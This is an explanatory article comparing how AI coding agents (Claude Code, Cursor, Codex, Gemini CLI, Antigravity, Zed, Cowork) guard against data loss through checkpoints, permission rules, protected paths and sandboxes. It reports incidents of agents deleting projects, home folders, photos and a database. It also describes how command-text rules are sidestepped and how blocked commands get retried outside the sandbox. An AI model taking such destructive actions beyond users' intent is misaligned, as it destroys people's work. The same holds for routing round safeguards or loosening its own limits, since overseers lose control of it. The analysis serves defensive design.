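Google's *Checkpointing* describes a broader snapshot in Gemini CLI. When the user approves an edit, the harness saves the whole project in a hidden "shadow" git repository in the user's home folder. It also saves the conversation and the pending edit. The `/restore` command restores the project and conversation, then offers the edit again.

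In the settings example, Gemini CLI would have saved the whole project before the agent's first edit. Restoring that snapshot would undo later changes made by shell commands as well as those made by the user. It would bring back `old-settings.json`, provided the shadow repository included it (git normally skips files listed in a project's `.gitignore`). It would also undo the colour fix in `styles.css` if the user had made it after the snapshot.

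Gemini CLI's checkpoints are off by default, and users have to edit a settings file to turn them on. Google's two examples of tools that trigger a checkpoint both edit files, so a session of only shell commands may never produce one. Anuraag Gupta lost his files in a session much like that. Google presents the feature as a way to experiment safely. An example in its guide is dated June 22, 2025, which suggests that the feature existed before Gupta's loss in July.

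Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* explains that its Hermes Agent, which saves whole-project snapshots in a similar shadow repository, now leaves the feature off because most users never roll back and the accumulated snapshots take up storage. GitHub's Copilot CLI, by contrast, takes a snapshot of the workspace at every prompt, and its guide lists shell commands among the actions whose changes a user can undo. The lack of undo for shell commands in Claude Code and Cursor is therefore a design choice, at least for files inside the project.

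Codex used to have an undo command. At each turn, it saved the project as a "ghost commit", a git commit that belongs to no branch and so doesn't clutter the project's history. OpenAI said the tool captured the whole working folder, which should have included changes that shell commands made to files git didn't ignore. OpenAI later turned the feature off by default in a code change titled "un-ship undo". *Commit Graph* (2026), OpenAI's log of changes to the code, shows that the company removed the snapshots altogether on April 27, 2026. Anything that still called undo would get only a notice that it was unavailable.

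The log entry doesn't include a reason for the decision. Vaughan writes that the experimental command caused more problems than it solved. A user in the forum thread *Creating snapshots of previous states* recalls that few people used it and that it was hard to maintain. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from OpenAI.

Users were still asking for the command in August 2026. The thread */undo and Conversation Pollution in Codex* relays advice from OpenAI's Eric Traut to commit work with git or have Codex undo its own changes. Git can restore files that somebody has committed, but asking the agent is much less reliable because it can't recreate a file whose contents it never read. The user who started the thread cared less about lost files than about removing wrong turns from the conversation, because they keep influencing the model if they stay there.

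| Tool | What it saves | Where | On by default | Can undo a shell deletion in the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files changed by its editing tools, and the conversation | On the user's computer | Yes | Only if it had already edited the file |
| Cursor | Files modified by the agent | On the user's computer, apart from git | Yes | Not reliably |
| Gemini CLI | The whole project, the conversation and the pending edit | In the user's home folder | No | Yes, if a snapshot contains the file |
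| Codex | Nothing, since April 2026 | None | No undo | No |

Codex users have to set up their own protection. Vaughan recommends committing before and after each session and explains how to make Codex commit automatically before every file edit or shell command. He also notes that the Codex desktop app gives each task its own worktree, a second working copy of the project, so a bad command there needn't affect the copy the user is working in.

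Whether snapshots survive also depends on where the tool stores them. Gemini CLI's shadow repository survives the deletion of the project folder, but a command that empties the home folder deletes both the project and its snapshots. Zhong and colleagues describe a Cursor user whose agent deleted most of a project and then crashed, destroying the checkpoints needed to recover it.

The restore function can also lose files. A reply in *Critical Data Loss Bug*, on Cursor's forum, acknowledges a bug that made undo delete files instead of reverting them, and advises users to commit before rolling back. *Revert/Restore Checkpoint Button Missing* describes another bug, in mid-2026, that made the restore button disappear, so users had to use the editor's separate file history. In *Bug Report*, a user of Google's Antigravity complains that restoring an earlier point deleted files from later turns.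 That would be correct for files the agent created after that point, but alarming for any that already existed.

### YoloFS: tracking changes in the file system

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, which tracks changes one level lower, at the file system. The file system is the part of the operating system that stores files and finds them by name. Editing tools, `rm` and scripts that call other scripts all have to go through it. YoloFS sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary file system, so it can record which files a command changes without interpreting the command.

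YoloFS first stages the agent's changes, keeping them apart from the real files. When a command opens an existing file for writing, YoloFS makes a copy and the command changes the copy. When a command deletes a file, YoloFS hides the file from the agent and leaves the real one in place. The agent sees the project with all its changes made. At the end of the session, the user reviews a list of the changes and either commits them to the real file system or discards them. The agent can't make that decision. In the settings example, `old-settings.json` would still exist when the user opened the list, and discarding the agent's changes would not affect the colour fix.

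YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot and try another approach. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the user can see what happened and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Undoing a change doesn't help once an agent has read a password and sent it somewhere. To guard against this, YoloFS uses what the paper calls progressive permission. Each file or folder has a rule that allows access, denies it, allows only reading, or requires the user's approval. Suppose a malicious script hidden in a routine build tries to read the user's private login key. An ordinary permission prompt would show only the build command. YoloFS pauses the script and prompts the user about the key, and it can save the answer as a rule. If nobody answers,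 it eventually denies access.

The researchers tested whether an agent would use this information to correct itself. They wrote 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command, such as one that checks code for errors, also deleted or overwrote files. In some tasks the agent could read the harmful script beforehand, while in others the harmful code was in a compiled program with no source code. The researchers used Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 and did not tell it to watch for damage.

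Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed 10 of the 11 tasks. In the remaining task, it decompiled the program and asked the user before running it. With YoloFS, the agent noticed the damage and undid it in 8 of the 11. In one of these, a code checker deleted two files, which the agent called "unusual for a linting tool" before undoing the deletion. In the other three, the agent accepted the changes as part of the job. For example, one deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. YoloFS still held those changes for review, so the real files were unharmed in all 11 tasks.

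The result supports the idea, but the test was narrow. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so a deleted file was easier to notice than it would be among the output of a large build. The agent was also given both a list of changed files and a way to undo the changes, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A maker might get some of the benefit just by showing the agent the list.

The researchers also did not test whether people would catch the three harmful changes that the agent accepted. In a separate speed test based on work on the Linux kernel, the final commit involved more than 100,000 files, and nobody would read a list that long. A user who approves prompts without reading them may well approve the final list the same way.

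Another experiment measured how often YoloFS interrupts the user with questions. It used 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file, some inside the project and some outside it. An automated driver answered the questions in place of a person.

| Agent | Tasks completed | User decisions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
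| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS roughly halved the interruptions in Claude Code without reducing its success rate. Codex did just as well without YoloFS, because its sandbox lets commands change workspace files freely and Codex asks for permission only when a command needs more access. Unlike Codex's sandbox, YoloFS can undo changes inside the workspace. Tests of single operations also show little about longer jobs, in which an agent may touch many unfamiliar folders.

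YoloFS slows work down very little. Reading and writing a large file took about as long as on an ordinary Linux file system, and the kernel workload needed only an extra 3.5 seconds for the final commit. The bigger drawbacks are practical. YoloFS runs only on Linux, while the Gemini, Antigravity and Claude Code losses described earlier happened on Windows and Mac computers. Users also have to work differently, because an editor running outside YoloFS shows the old files until the user commits the agent's changes.

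YoloFS can't undo what a command does on another computer. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume at Railway changed no files on the developer's machine, so YoloFS would have had nothing to stage. It might have asked for permission before the agent read the file containing the token, but in the researchers' tests it allowed access inside the project without asking.

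## Command rules, deletion protection and protected paths

Permission rules apply before a command runs, unlike checkpoints, which help after a bad command has run. A rule can match the tool the model calls, the text of a command, or a file path. Most of these controls work well against the mistake their makers had in mind, but poorly when the agent makes the same mistake another way.

### Allow, ask and deny rules

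In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent can read files in the workspace and run a fixed set of harmless shell commands, such as `ls` and `cat`, without approval. Most other commands need the user's approval. Users can change these defaults with rules. An allow rule lets a matching action run without approval, an ask rule requires approval every time, and a deny rule blocks the action.

Anthropic says Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later one is more specific. Suppose a user denies every command that starts with `aws`, the program for controlling Amazon's cloud, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which only lists stored files. Claude Code still blocks `aws s3 ls`. This makes exceptions awkward to write, but it prevents an allow rule added later from weakening a ban.

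A rule that names only a tool covers every use of it. If a user denies `Bash`, the shell tool, Claude Code removes it from the list of tools the model receives. Denying `Bash(git push *)` leaves the shell available but blocks commands that begin with `git push`, because the asterisk matches any text. Rules for reading and editing match paths instead, so `Edit(/docs/**)` covers everything in the project's `docs` folder.

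Many users create allow rules by answering permission prompts, without opening a settings file. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, for example, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again", which saves a rule allowing that command in later sessions anywhere in the same repository. If the user approves a chain of commands this way, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval. It also checks each command in a chain separately, so permission to run one doesn't extend to the others.

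The harness enforces these rules regardless of how the model interprets them. Jason Lemkin's code freeze on Replit had no such enforcement. Claude Code's automatic reviewer can also enforce an instruction from the conversation, but the harness can drop that instruction when it shortens a long session. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

### Why matching the text of a command is weak

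Suppose a user sets Claude Code to deny every command that begins with `rm` but allow `npm run *`, because the project's own scripts are routine. One of those scripts, `clean`, deletes the `build` folder, which the next build will recreate. Claude Code will block the agent from running `rm -rf build` but let it delete the same folder with `npm run clean` without prompting the user.

Nothing has gone wrong in this example. The project's developers wrote the script for this purpose, and the agent may well have chosen it because it was tidier. But the user's rule against deletion didn't apply, because the model's command doesn't contain `rm`.

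Anthropic says that a deny or ask rule covers the form of a command that Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program". Similarly, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, a rule against reading or editing a file applies to Claude Code's own file tools and to shell commands it recognises, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself. Only the operating system can block every program from accessing the file.

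Anthropic has gradually made the rules match more forms of the same command. Its release notes describe fixes that extended deny rules to commands started through helper programs such as `sudo`, and stopped a general permission for the search program `find` from covering its delete option. An agent that deletes the wrong folder is usually not trying to evade the rules, so a rule that covers the common forms of a command will catch many accidents.

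Allow rules can also permit far more than intended. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions, and Claude Code suspends allow rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, including those for package scripts such as `npm run`. It restores the rules when the session leaves auto mode.

In another mode, acceptEdits, approval depends mainly on a file's location. The mode lets the agent edit files without prompts and also approves common file commands, including `rm` and `mv`, if their targets are inside the workspace. This is convenient, but riskier for users with uncommitted work than for those who have committed everything to git.

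### Deleting the root or home folder

In full-access mode, Claude Code still requires the user's confirmation before deleting the root of the file system or the user's home folder, unless the user has switched that prompt off. The check applies to `rm` and `rmdir` commands whose targets Claude Code recognises as critical paths, which also include the workspace, the folders that contain it, and the folders directly under the root. Allow rules cannot approve these deletions in advance.

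The command that wiped a Mac in December 2025 listed the home folder after three project folders, so the current check should detect it. The check should also detect the command in a case Docker describes from the previous month. Claude Code had mistakenly created a folder named `~` and later tried to delete it, but the shell interpreted `~` as the home folder, and the agent deleted that instead.

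Some dangerous commands don't name a critical path. A script may store a folder's location in a variable called `DIR` and then run `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` to empty the folder. If `DIR` is blank, the target becomes `/*`, which is everything under the root. Claude Code treats such commands as critical too, and its prompt includes instructions for rewriting them so that the shell stops with an error when the variable is blank.

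In full-access mode and auto mode, the prompt in the terminal has a two-minute limit. If nobody answers, Claude Code refuses the command and gives the model alternative instructions, so an unattended job can continue. After three unanswered prompts, it immediately refuses further deletions of this kind until the user sends a new message. This design is sensible because people choose these modes so they can leave the agent unattended.

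The prompt also shows the reason, "Dangerous rm operation on critical path", followed by the path. This warning would have been useful to Mike Wolak, who approved a command in October 2025 without being warned how much it would delete.

Claude Code is stricter on Windows. In every mode, it refuses to run PowerShell's `Remove-Item` command on the home folder or the root of a drive. The difference makes sense because Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows.

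The older guide calls the prompt a "circuit breaker against model error". That description fits accidents like the wiped Mac, but it doesn't show that the prompt was added because of that one. Since version 2.1.311, users have been able to turn the prompt off in full-access mode with a setting whose name includes "even more dangerously".

Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss commands. It covers only certain deletion commands, so another program that the user has approved could still delete a critical path.

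### Protected paths

Claude Code's list of protected paths includes `.git`, where git keeps a project's history, and `.claude`, which holds Claude Code's settings. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) said the list also covered shell startup files, such as `.zshenv`, and the settings files of several build tools.

Many of these files can cause code to run later. The shell runs its startup file whenever the user opens a terminal, and Git can run scripts stored in `.git` when somebody commits. An agent that could freely edit `.claude` could also change the rules that limit it. Protected paths therefore do more to stop an agent from planting code or loosening its own limits than to stop it from losing somebody's work. The list doesn't cover ordinary source code, photos or local databases, although protecting `.git` helps keep committed work recoverable.

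The protection is on by default. In acceptEdits mode, Claude Code pauses before writing to protected paths, though it lets the agent edit other files in the workspace freely. In auto mode, the second model reviews the change. An ordinary allow rule can't approve the change in advance.

Full-access mode no longer prompts the user before the agent changes a protected path. Anthropic removed those prompts from the mode around the start of May 2026 but kept the ones for catastrophic deletions. The agent can therefore rewrite a settings file without a prompt, but by default the user still gets one before it deletes the home folder.

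The sandbox offers stronger protection because the operating system blocks shell commands from writing to protected paths. But Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* says the sandbox is off by default. Codex relies on its own sandbox to shield protected paths, so they lose that protection in full-access mode, which has no sandbox.

On October 30, 2026, Anthropic added an optional setting that covers everything outside the working folders instead of a list of names. When on, it blocks Claude Code's editing tools from writing there in every mode, including full access, but it doesn't govern shell commands.

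### Cursor's settings

By default, Cursor asks before running terminal commands. Users can relax this through Run Modes, formerly called Auto-Run. One option is an allowlist of commands that run without approval. Another, Auto-review, runs calls known to be safe, puts shell commands in a sandbox when it can, and has a second model review the rest. Tech Dev Notes' *Run Modes* (2026), a copy of Cursor's guide from June, describes Auto-review as the safest useful setup for most people.

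Cursor calls these modes "best-effort guardrails rather than a hard security boundary" and says commands may get past the allowlist. It also offers a full-access mode, Run Everything, but tells users never to use it because it skips all safety checks.

Two further settings deal with files. File-Deletion Protection makes the agent ask before it deletes a file, and External-File Protection restricts changes outside the workspace. Both depend on how the agent makes the change, so even together they may not stop it from deleting somebody's Documents folder.

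In the thread *Agent deletes critical files without confirmation*, a user reported losing files in IAmX. Cursor's staff asked whether the agent had deleted them directly or through the terminal, and pointed to two precautions, setting Auto-Run to always ask and forbidding the agent to delete files. In another thread, *Claude Code Assassin ==> Cursor Support Hides*, a user complained that the deletion setting appeared only when Auto-Run was on, and they had deliberately left it off. They also cited another user's report that the protection didn't stop a deletion made through PowerShell. That evidence is second-hand, but it fits what Cursor's staff later said about External-File Protection.

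| Control | What it matches | Default | In full-access mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code allow rules | A tool, a command's text or a path | Set by the user | No effect |
| Claude Code ask and deny rules | A tool, a command's text or a path | Set by the user | Still apply |
| Claude Code critical paths | The target of a deletion command | On | Still apply, but the user can turn off the prompt for `rm` |
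| Claude Code protected paths | Writes to listed files and folders | On | Don't apply |
| Cursor allowlist | A command's text or an outside tool | Terminal commands need approval | Every command runs |
| Cursor File-Deletion Protection | Deletion of a file, reportedly not through PowerShell | Off in March 2026, according to a user | Cursor says all safety checks are skipped |
| Cursor External-File Protection | The path given to a file tool | Apparently on in March 2026 | Cursor says all safety checks are skipped |

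### Deletions outside the workspace in Cursor

Two forum threads about versions of Cursor built in March 2026 show how these settings could fail. One describes a small test, and the other describes a serious loss.

In *Agents deleting files outside workspace without confirmation?*, a Linux user asked Cursor's agent to delete a file outside the workspace, and it did so without a confirmation prompt. The user was using the default configuration, with File-Deletion Protection off, and had understood from the documentation that the agent could write only inside the workspace. Another user objected that someone who tells an agent to delete a file has already given permission. That is reasonable for this test, but a boundary should also stop an agent from deleting a file outside the workspace when it picks the wrong one.

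Cursor's staff confirmed that this was a bug. External-File Protection checked the agent's writes to files outside the workspace, but not its deletions. The agent had used Cursor's own file tool for the deletion, not the terminal. Staff suggested turning on File-Deletion Protection in the meantime and later said that an update had fixed the problem. Nobody in the thread reported losing anything important.

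*Critical incident* describes a much worse loss, but what happened is much less clear. A Windows user reported that the agent had acted outside the repository, deleted saved Windows credentials, damaged installed programs and deleted the Documents folder, which contained source code. The user kept the logs but didn't publish them because they might contain sensitive information.

Staff replied that destructive shell commands outside the repository were a known issue. They said External-File Protection limited only the tools for editing and writing files, not terminal commands. On a Mac, a sandbox added another layer of protection, but Windows then had no equivalent, so a command could reach the whole disk. Because the product worked this way, fixing the bug in the Linux report would have made no difference.

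A later post in the thread gave an example of a command that a user might approve, which copied several folders and ended by deleting one. The staff member agreed that a chain like this can look harmless, and said that Windows shells have trouble with quotation marks, which can make a command delete the wrong path. These shells also handle brackets inconsistently, and the folder names in the example contained several brackets.

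That explanation is plausible, but the thread doesn't confirm it. It doesn't show which command deleted the Documents folder, or whether the user had turned on Auto-Run, allowed deletion commands or approved a prompt. Staff invited the user to send the logs privately, and gave their general explanation before publishing any review of them. They did confirm that the product could fail in this way.

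For the time being, staff recommended turning off Auto-Run or removing from the allowlist every command that deletes, moves or cleans up files. They also advised keeping backups and doing risky work in the cloud, a container or a virtual machine. They gave no date for a change. Staff pointed out to another user that Auto-Run was optional and that commands needed confirmation by default, but this makes the user responsible for spotting the last few words of a long command.

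### The Claude Cowork photo deletion

Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork in January 2026 to bring the abilities of Claude Code to general office work. The agent can read and change files in a folder the user chooses. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop on February 7, and it deleted about 15 years of family photos.

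dev.ua quotes Davidov's account that Cowork asked for permission to delete temporary Office files, and that he gave it. While reorganising the photos, the agent then deleted the folder containing them. Landymore, in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to “Organize” Wife’s PC*, quotes a screenshot in which Claude explained that its script had run `rm -rf` on what it took to be a separate, empty folder. Davidov's own version is that it had been trying to rename something.

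The folder held more than 15,000 photos, according to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*. The agent had deleted them with a shell command, so they weren't in the Trash. Time Machine, Apple's backup program, didn't help, and neither did disk recovery software. Apple's support staff then told Davidov about an iCloud feature that keeps deleted files for 30 days, and he got the photos back. This account relies on his posts and the model's explanation of its own mistake, so the loss is better supported than the exact cause.

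Anthropic's Cowork now has three modes for a folder: read-only, read-write and read-write-no-delete. In the last mode, the agent can create and change files but can't delete them. Anthropic presents the modes as a way to limit damage and show users what the agent can access, and doesn't connect them with Davidov's photos.

Cowork runs shell commands inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. It mounts the user's chosen folder there so that commands can reach the files, and the mount can limit what they do to them. If the mount doesn't allow deletion, `rm -rf` fails, and so does a Python script that tries to delete the same file. A rule that only checks the command's text for `rm` could miss the script.

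According to *Reversing Claude CoWork*, an independent analysis of Cowork's code that began at the end of January 2026, the program mounted a folder for reading and writing but not deletion. If a deletion failed, the agent could call a tool to request permission, and Cowork then showed the user a prompt naming the folder. If the user agreed, Cowork added deletion rights to the mount.

The no-delete mode therefore probably existed before February 7, but this isn't certain, because Anthropic gives no date for its introduction and the analysis could be based on a version released after the photos disappeared. The mode was probably not a response to Davidov's case.

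If the mode existed by then, one click could have ended its protection of Davidov's photos. He thought he was approving the deletion of temporary Office files, but the permission described in the analysis applied to a whole folder, so granting it would also have let the agent delete the photos stored alongside them. His posts don't show whether Cowork requested that permission or just asked an ordinary question in the conversation. If it was an ordinary question, his answer needn't have changed any technical limit.

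Anthropic designed Cowork on the assumption that office workers shouldn't have to judge shell commands. A prompt that names a folder is easier to understand than a command, but it still has to make clear that permission covers everything in the folder. A more careful design would ask about the specific files or move them to the Trash first.

An agent that can write to a folder can replace a good file's contents with bad ones, even if it isn't allowed to delete files. Read-only mode prevents both overwriting and deletion, but it also prevents the agent from tidying the folder.

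## Operating-system sandboxes and which tools turn them on

Zed, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, already let users ban commands by name. It added a sandbox because an agent can get around such a ban. The operating system enforces a sandbox's limits no matter how a command is written.

### How a sandbox confines a command

To delete a file, a program has to request the deletion from the kernel, the core of the operating system, through a system call. `rm`, Python scripts and build tools all have to do this, so a limit in the kernel applies to all of them.

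When the harness starts a command inside a sandbox, the kernel attaches the limits to the running command, or process. Any process that this one starts inherits the limits and can't remove them. If the agent runs `npm run clean` and that script starts a shell that runs `rm`, the limits still apply to `rm`. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the tools that Codex confines this way.

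The makers build their sandboxes from a few operating-system features:

- Seatbelt is part of macOS. The harness writes a profile of what a command may do, then starts the command through a program called `sandbox-exec`.
- Bubblewrap is a Linux program that gives a command its own view of the disk. The harness can present the whole disk as read-only and then make only the project folder writable.
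- Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, leaves the view of the disk alone and attaches to the process a list of folders it may read or change.
- Seccomp, also part of the Linux kernel, blocks chosen types of system call. Codex uses it to cut off the network.

On a Mac, all the tools compared below can use Seatbelt. The tools vary more on Linux. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*, found that Codex combined Landlock with seccomp in November 2025, but by June 2026 OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed bubblewrap with seccomp. Cursor uses Landlock and falls back on bubblewrap. The main difference for users is that a Mac needs no setup, while Linux users may have to install bubblewrap, which some versions of Ubuntu block until the user changes a security setting.

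Blocking all network access is simple, but allowing only some sites requires a proxy, a program that relays traffic. In Anthropic's Claude Code, sandboxed commands can't connect to the internet directly. Their connections go through a proxy on the user's machine, which checks each host against a list of allowed domains that starts empty.

### Two mistaken deletions

Suppose Ana keeps the code for an online shop in `/home/ana/shop` and starts an agent there. The sandbox lets commands read the whole disk but write only in `shop` and a temporary folder. While tidying up, the agent runs `rm -rf ~/`. The command is meant to delete a folder inside the project, but `~/` is Ana's home folder.

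1. The harness starts a shell inside the sandbox, and the kernel attaches the limits to it.
2. The shell replaces `~/` with `/home/ana/` and starts `rm`, which inherits the limits.
3. `rm` lists what is in the home folder, since reading is allowed, and asks the kernel to delete `/home/ana/Documents/tax.pdf`.
4. That path is outside the writable folders, so the kernel refuses. `rm` prints an error and tries the next file.

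Ana's documents, photos and settings survive, but the shop's code may be deleted. `rm` continues after a deletion is blocked, and when it reaches `/home/ana/shop`, it has permission to delete the files there.

If the agent instead runs `rm -rf /home/ana/shop`, the kernel deletes every file, because they are all in the writable folder. An agent needs permission to delete project files for ordinary work, such as clearing out an old build, and that permission also covers deletions made by mistake. Anthropic warns that any isolation that leaves the project writable also leaves the code open to changes.

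Protected paths reduce the damage in the second case. Codex and Zed keep the project's `.git` folder read-only inside the sandbox, so Ana could still restore everything she had committed. She would lose her uncommitted edits, her local database and the file containing her passwords. Cursor's examples of protected paths include `.git/config` and `.git/hooks`, which contain settings and scripts but not the commit history.

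A read-only `.git` folder also blocks `git reset --hard`, one of the commands that most often destroy uncommitted work. The command has to write to `.git` before it discards any edits, so it fails in the sandbox. `git clean`, which deletes files that git isn't tracking, doesn't need to write there, so it still works. The restriction prevents the agent from committing its own work inside the sandbox too. In Zed, sandboxed commands can't write to `.git` even if the user approves writing anywhere on the disk.

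### What happens after a refusal

When the sandbox refuses a command, the harness sends the error back to the model, which may then request to run the same command outside the sandbox. This is often reasonable, since some development tools don't work inside a sandbox, but it means a mistaken command could still run after being blocked.

When Claude Code retries a command outside the sandbox, it asks the user first in Manual mode, with a prompt titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". In auto mode, a second model decides whether to allow the retry. If the user combines the sandbox with full-access mode, most retries run without a prompt, so the sandbox may do little more than delay the command. The separate check on deleting the home folder still applies.

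Allow rules can have the same effect. A rule that approves `npm run *` also approves retrying those scripts outside the sandbox after a failure, which the user probably didn't intend when clicking "don't ask again". Users can turn on strict sandbox mode to disable these retries.

The other makers also allow exceptions. Cursor has a second model review the retry. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* describes a prompt that lists the extra folders or network access a command needs. Approval lasts for that run only. According to Zed's *Sandboxing*, the agent must give a reason, and the user can grant access once, for the rest of the conversation, or permanently.

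The sandbox may also fail to start. If bubblewrap is missing, for example, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox unless the user has configured it to exit instead. Zed may do the same, with a warning in the command's output. Codex can fall back on a bundled helper, and it warns the user at startup if bubblewrap is missing or the helper can't run. Anthropic suggests testing the sandbox by having Claude try to create an empty file in the home folder. If the file appears, the sandbox probably isn't working.

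Even a working sandbox covers only part of the product. Claude Code's sandbox confines shell commands but not MCP servers (programs that connect the agent to other services) or the built-in editing tools, and the editing tools follow permission rules instead. Zed's sandbox doesn't cover Zed's editing tool either. An agent can also change a project file that later runs outside the sandbox, for instance when the user builds the program in an ordinary terminal. Developers have found and patched flaws in the sandboxes too.

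### The defaults in six tools

Codex, Cursor and Zed sandbox ordinary shell commands by default. Claude Code leaves the choice to the user, as does Gemini CLI, at least for its main sandbox. According to Google documentation quoted by the blogger DeepakNess, Antigravity's sandboxing was off by default, worked only on Macs, and might change in later releases. That statement is older, but it is the clearest one on Antigravity's default.

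For tools that leave the sandbox off by default, the table shows what a command can do once the user turns the sandbox on. WSL2 is Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows.

| Tool | Default | Can write | Can read | Network | Windows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | On | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | Almost the whole disk | Off | Native or WSL2 | OpenAI, June 2026 |
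| Claude Code | Off | Workspace, a temporary folder and folders the user adds, except protected paths | Most of the disk, including password files | Only hosts the user or permission mode allows | WSL2 only | Anthropic, December 2026 |
| Cursor | On, where the command can run in it | Workspace and temporary folders, except protected paths | Most of the disk | A built-in list of development sites, plus the user's own | WSL2 only | Cursor's *Run Modes*, November 2026 |
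| Gemini CLI | Off | Project folder | Most of the disk, with the default Mac profile | Open, with the default Mac profile | Native or in a container | Google, August 2026 |
| Antigravity | Off | Workspace and some system folders | Unclear | The user can switch it on or off | Not at first | DeepakNess, quoting Google, about April 2026 |
| Zed | On | Project folders, except git's data, and a temporary folder | Most of the disk | Off until the user approves | WSL2 only | Zed, since August 2026 |

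Cursor's *Terminal* describes the sandbox as the default for the agent's shell commands, which run in it without asking the user for approval. This is an exception to Cursor's general rule that terminal commands need approval. Gemini CLI also has a narrower sandbox that covers individual tools instead of the whole program. Google explains how to turn it off but doesn't say whether it is on by default, so some Gemini CLI users may have more protection than the table suggests.

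Codex also recommends letting the agent write to a project folder if git is tracking it, and read-only access otherwise. Read-only is a good default for someone who opens a folder of photos or office documents, because a sandbox that allowed writing there wouldn't stop the agent from deleting them, and git couldn't restore them.

By default, every sandbox with a clear read setting lets the agent read most of the disk. This matters for attacks that steal passwords, and it can matter for accidental deletion too. With any of these read settings, PocketOS's agent could still have found the key it used to delete the database at Railway, so whether the deletion succeeded would have depended on the network setting.

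By default, Codex wouldn't have let a shell command reach Railway without approval. Cursor's current list of allowed sites doesn't include Railway, so a sandboxed request would have failed and gone to the second model for review. But the list includes every address ending in `googleapis.com`, where programs send instructions to Google's cloud, so a similar mistake with a Google Cloud key could get through. Gemini CLI's default Mac profile leaves the network open, so turning on that sandbox wouldn't have prevented the deletion.

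### When the sandboxes arrived, and why

Willison found that OpenAI's Codex was already using `sandbox-exec` on Macs in April 2025, two months before the earliest of the four deletions described at the start. OpenAI says it uses the sandbox to spare users from approving every low-risk command and to let them rely on enforced limits instead of the agent's intentions.

Anthropic announced Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025, after the first incidents with other companies' agents. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) gives two reasons for the sandbox, approval fatigue and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. It mentions Claude deleting files the user didn't want deleted, but mainly as a possible result of prompt injection. Anthropic's later account of its safeguards also lists careless users and harmful actions that nobody requested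 as risks.

The sandbox was therefore available when Claude Code wiped a user's Mac that December, but users had to turn it on. It is still off by default a year later. The most likely reason is compatibility, because much of Anthropic's guide covers tools that need exceptions, although Anthropic doesn't give this reason in the guide.

Cursor introduced its sandbox on Macs with version 2.0 in October 2025. Staff wrote in the forum post *Agent Sandboxing* that sandboxed commands could read the disk but write only to the workspace and `/tmp`. In a February 2026 article, Cursor described versions for Linux and Windows and said it aimed to reduce interruptions while improving security. According to Plushcap's summary of the article, *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, Cursor was also concerned that users who approved commands automatically could lose data. The Windows version needs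 WSL2, which is why Cursor's staff could still say in March that Windows had no equivalent of the Mac sandbox.

Cursor made Auto-review, which uses the sandbox, its recommended default on May 29, 2026. Zed followed on August 5 with version 1.14.2, according to Zed's *Releases* (2026). Zed says an agent with no restrictions "can wreak havoc on your machine", while approving every action is tedious. But it designed the sandbox to withstand a deliberate attacker, which is harder than stopping an accidental `rm` command.

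Google gives the simplest explanation, listing the prevention of accidental damage and data loss as the first benefit of Gemini CLI's sandbox, but users have to turn the sandbox on. None of these explanations links a sandbox to a particular user's loss, whereas Replit made such a link when it separated its databases.

### The 84% fall in permission prompts

Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code.

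The reduction in approval prompts makes the agent much more convenient to use, but it doesn't show how many losses the sandbox prevented. Prompts fell because commands that stay inside the sandbox's boundary run without approval. Users approved about 93% of prompts anyway, so most of the eliminated prompts were probably for commands that would have run either way. To measure safety, Anthropic would have needed to count destructive commands or lost files.

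The number could improve while one kind of loss became more common. In Manual mode without a sandbox, Claude Code asks before running `rm -rf src`, and an alert user can stop it. With the sandbox's auto-allow setting, the same command runs without a prompt because `src` is inside the workspace. The sandbox strongly protects everything outside the project, but the user loses the prompt, which was a weak protection for the code inside it.

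That is probably a good trade for somebody who commits often. It may also make people more careful with the 16 remaining prompts, since those are more likely to concern something unusual, but Anthropic's figure doesn't measure that effect either.

### Google's changes to Antigravity

According to Agentpedia, a third-party guide, Google added a terminal sandbox to Antigravity in version 1.21.6, and it still worked only on Macs in April 2026. Whatever Google's reason for adding it, the first version couldn't have protected the Windows user whose D: drive Antigravity had wiped.

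One user, DeepakNess, turned the sandbox on and found that Antigravity kept asking for a command to change the ownership of a folder used by npm, a package manager. They soon turned the sandbox off again.

Later versions offer three security modes (Full access, Sandboxed and Strict). In the forum thread *Running commands causes agent stuck on "Working..." with Sandboxed mode*, a user found that the agent froze on a command that wrote "hello" to a file. The same command worked in Full access. Users in the thread *Antigravity 2.0.3* complained that the setting kept returning to Full access after they chose a safer mode, though one of them checked and concluded that only the display was wrong.

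These are individual complaints from a support forum, so we can't tell from them how often the sandbox failed. But they show how a safeguard can push people towards the riskiest setting. When the agent freezes, the quickest way for a user to finish the app is to turn off the sandbox.

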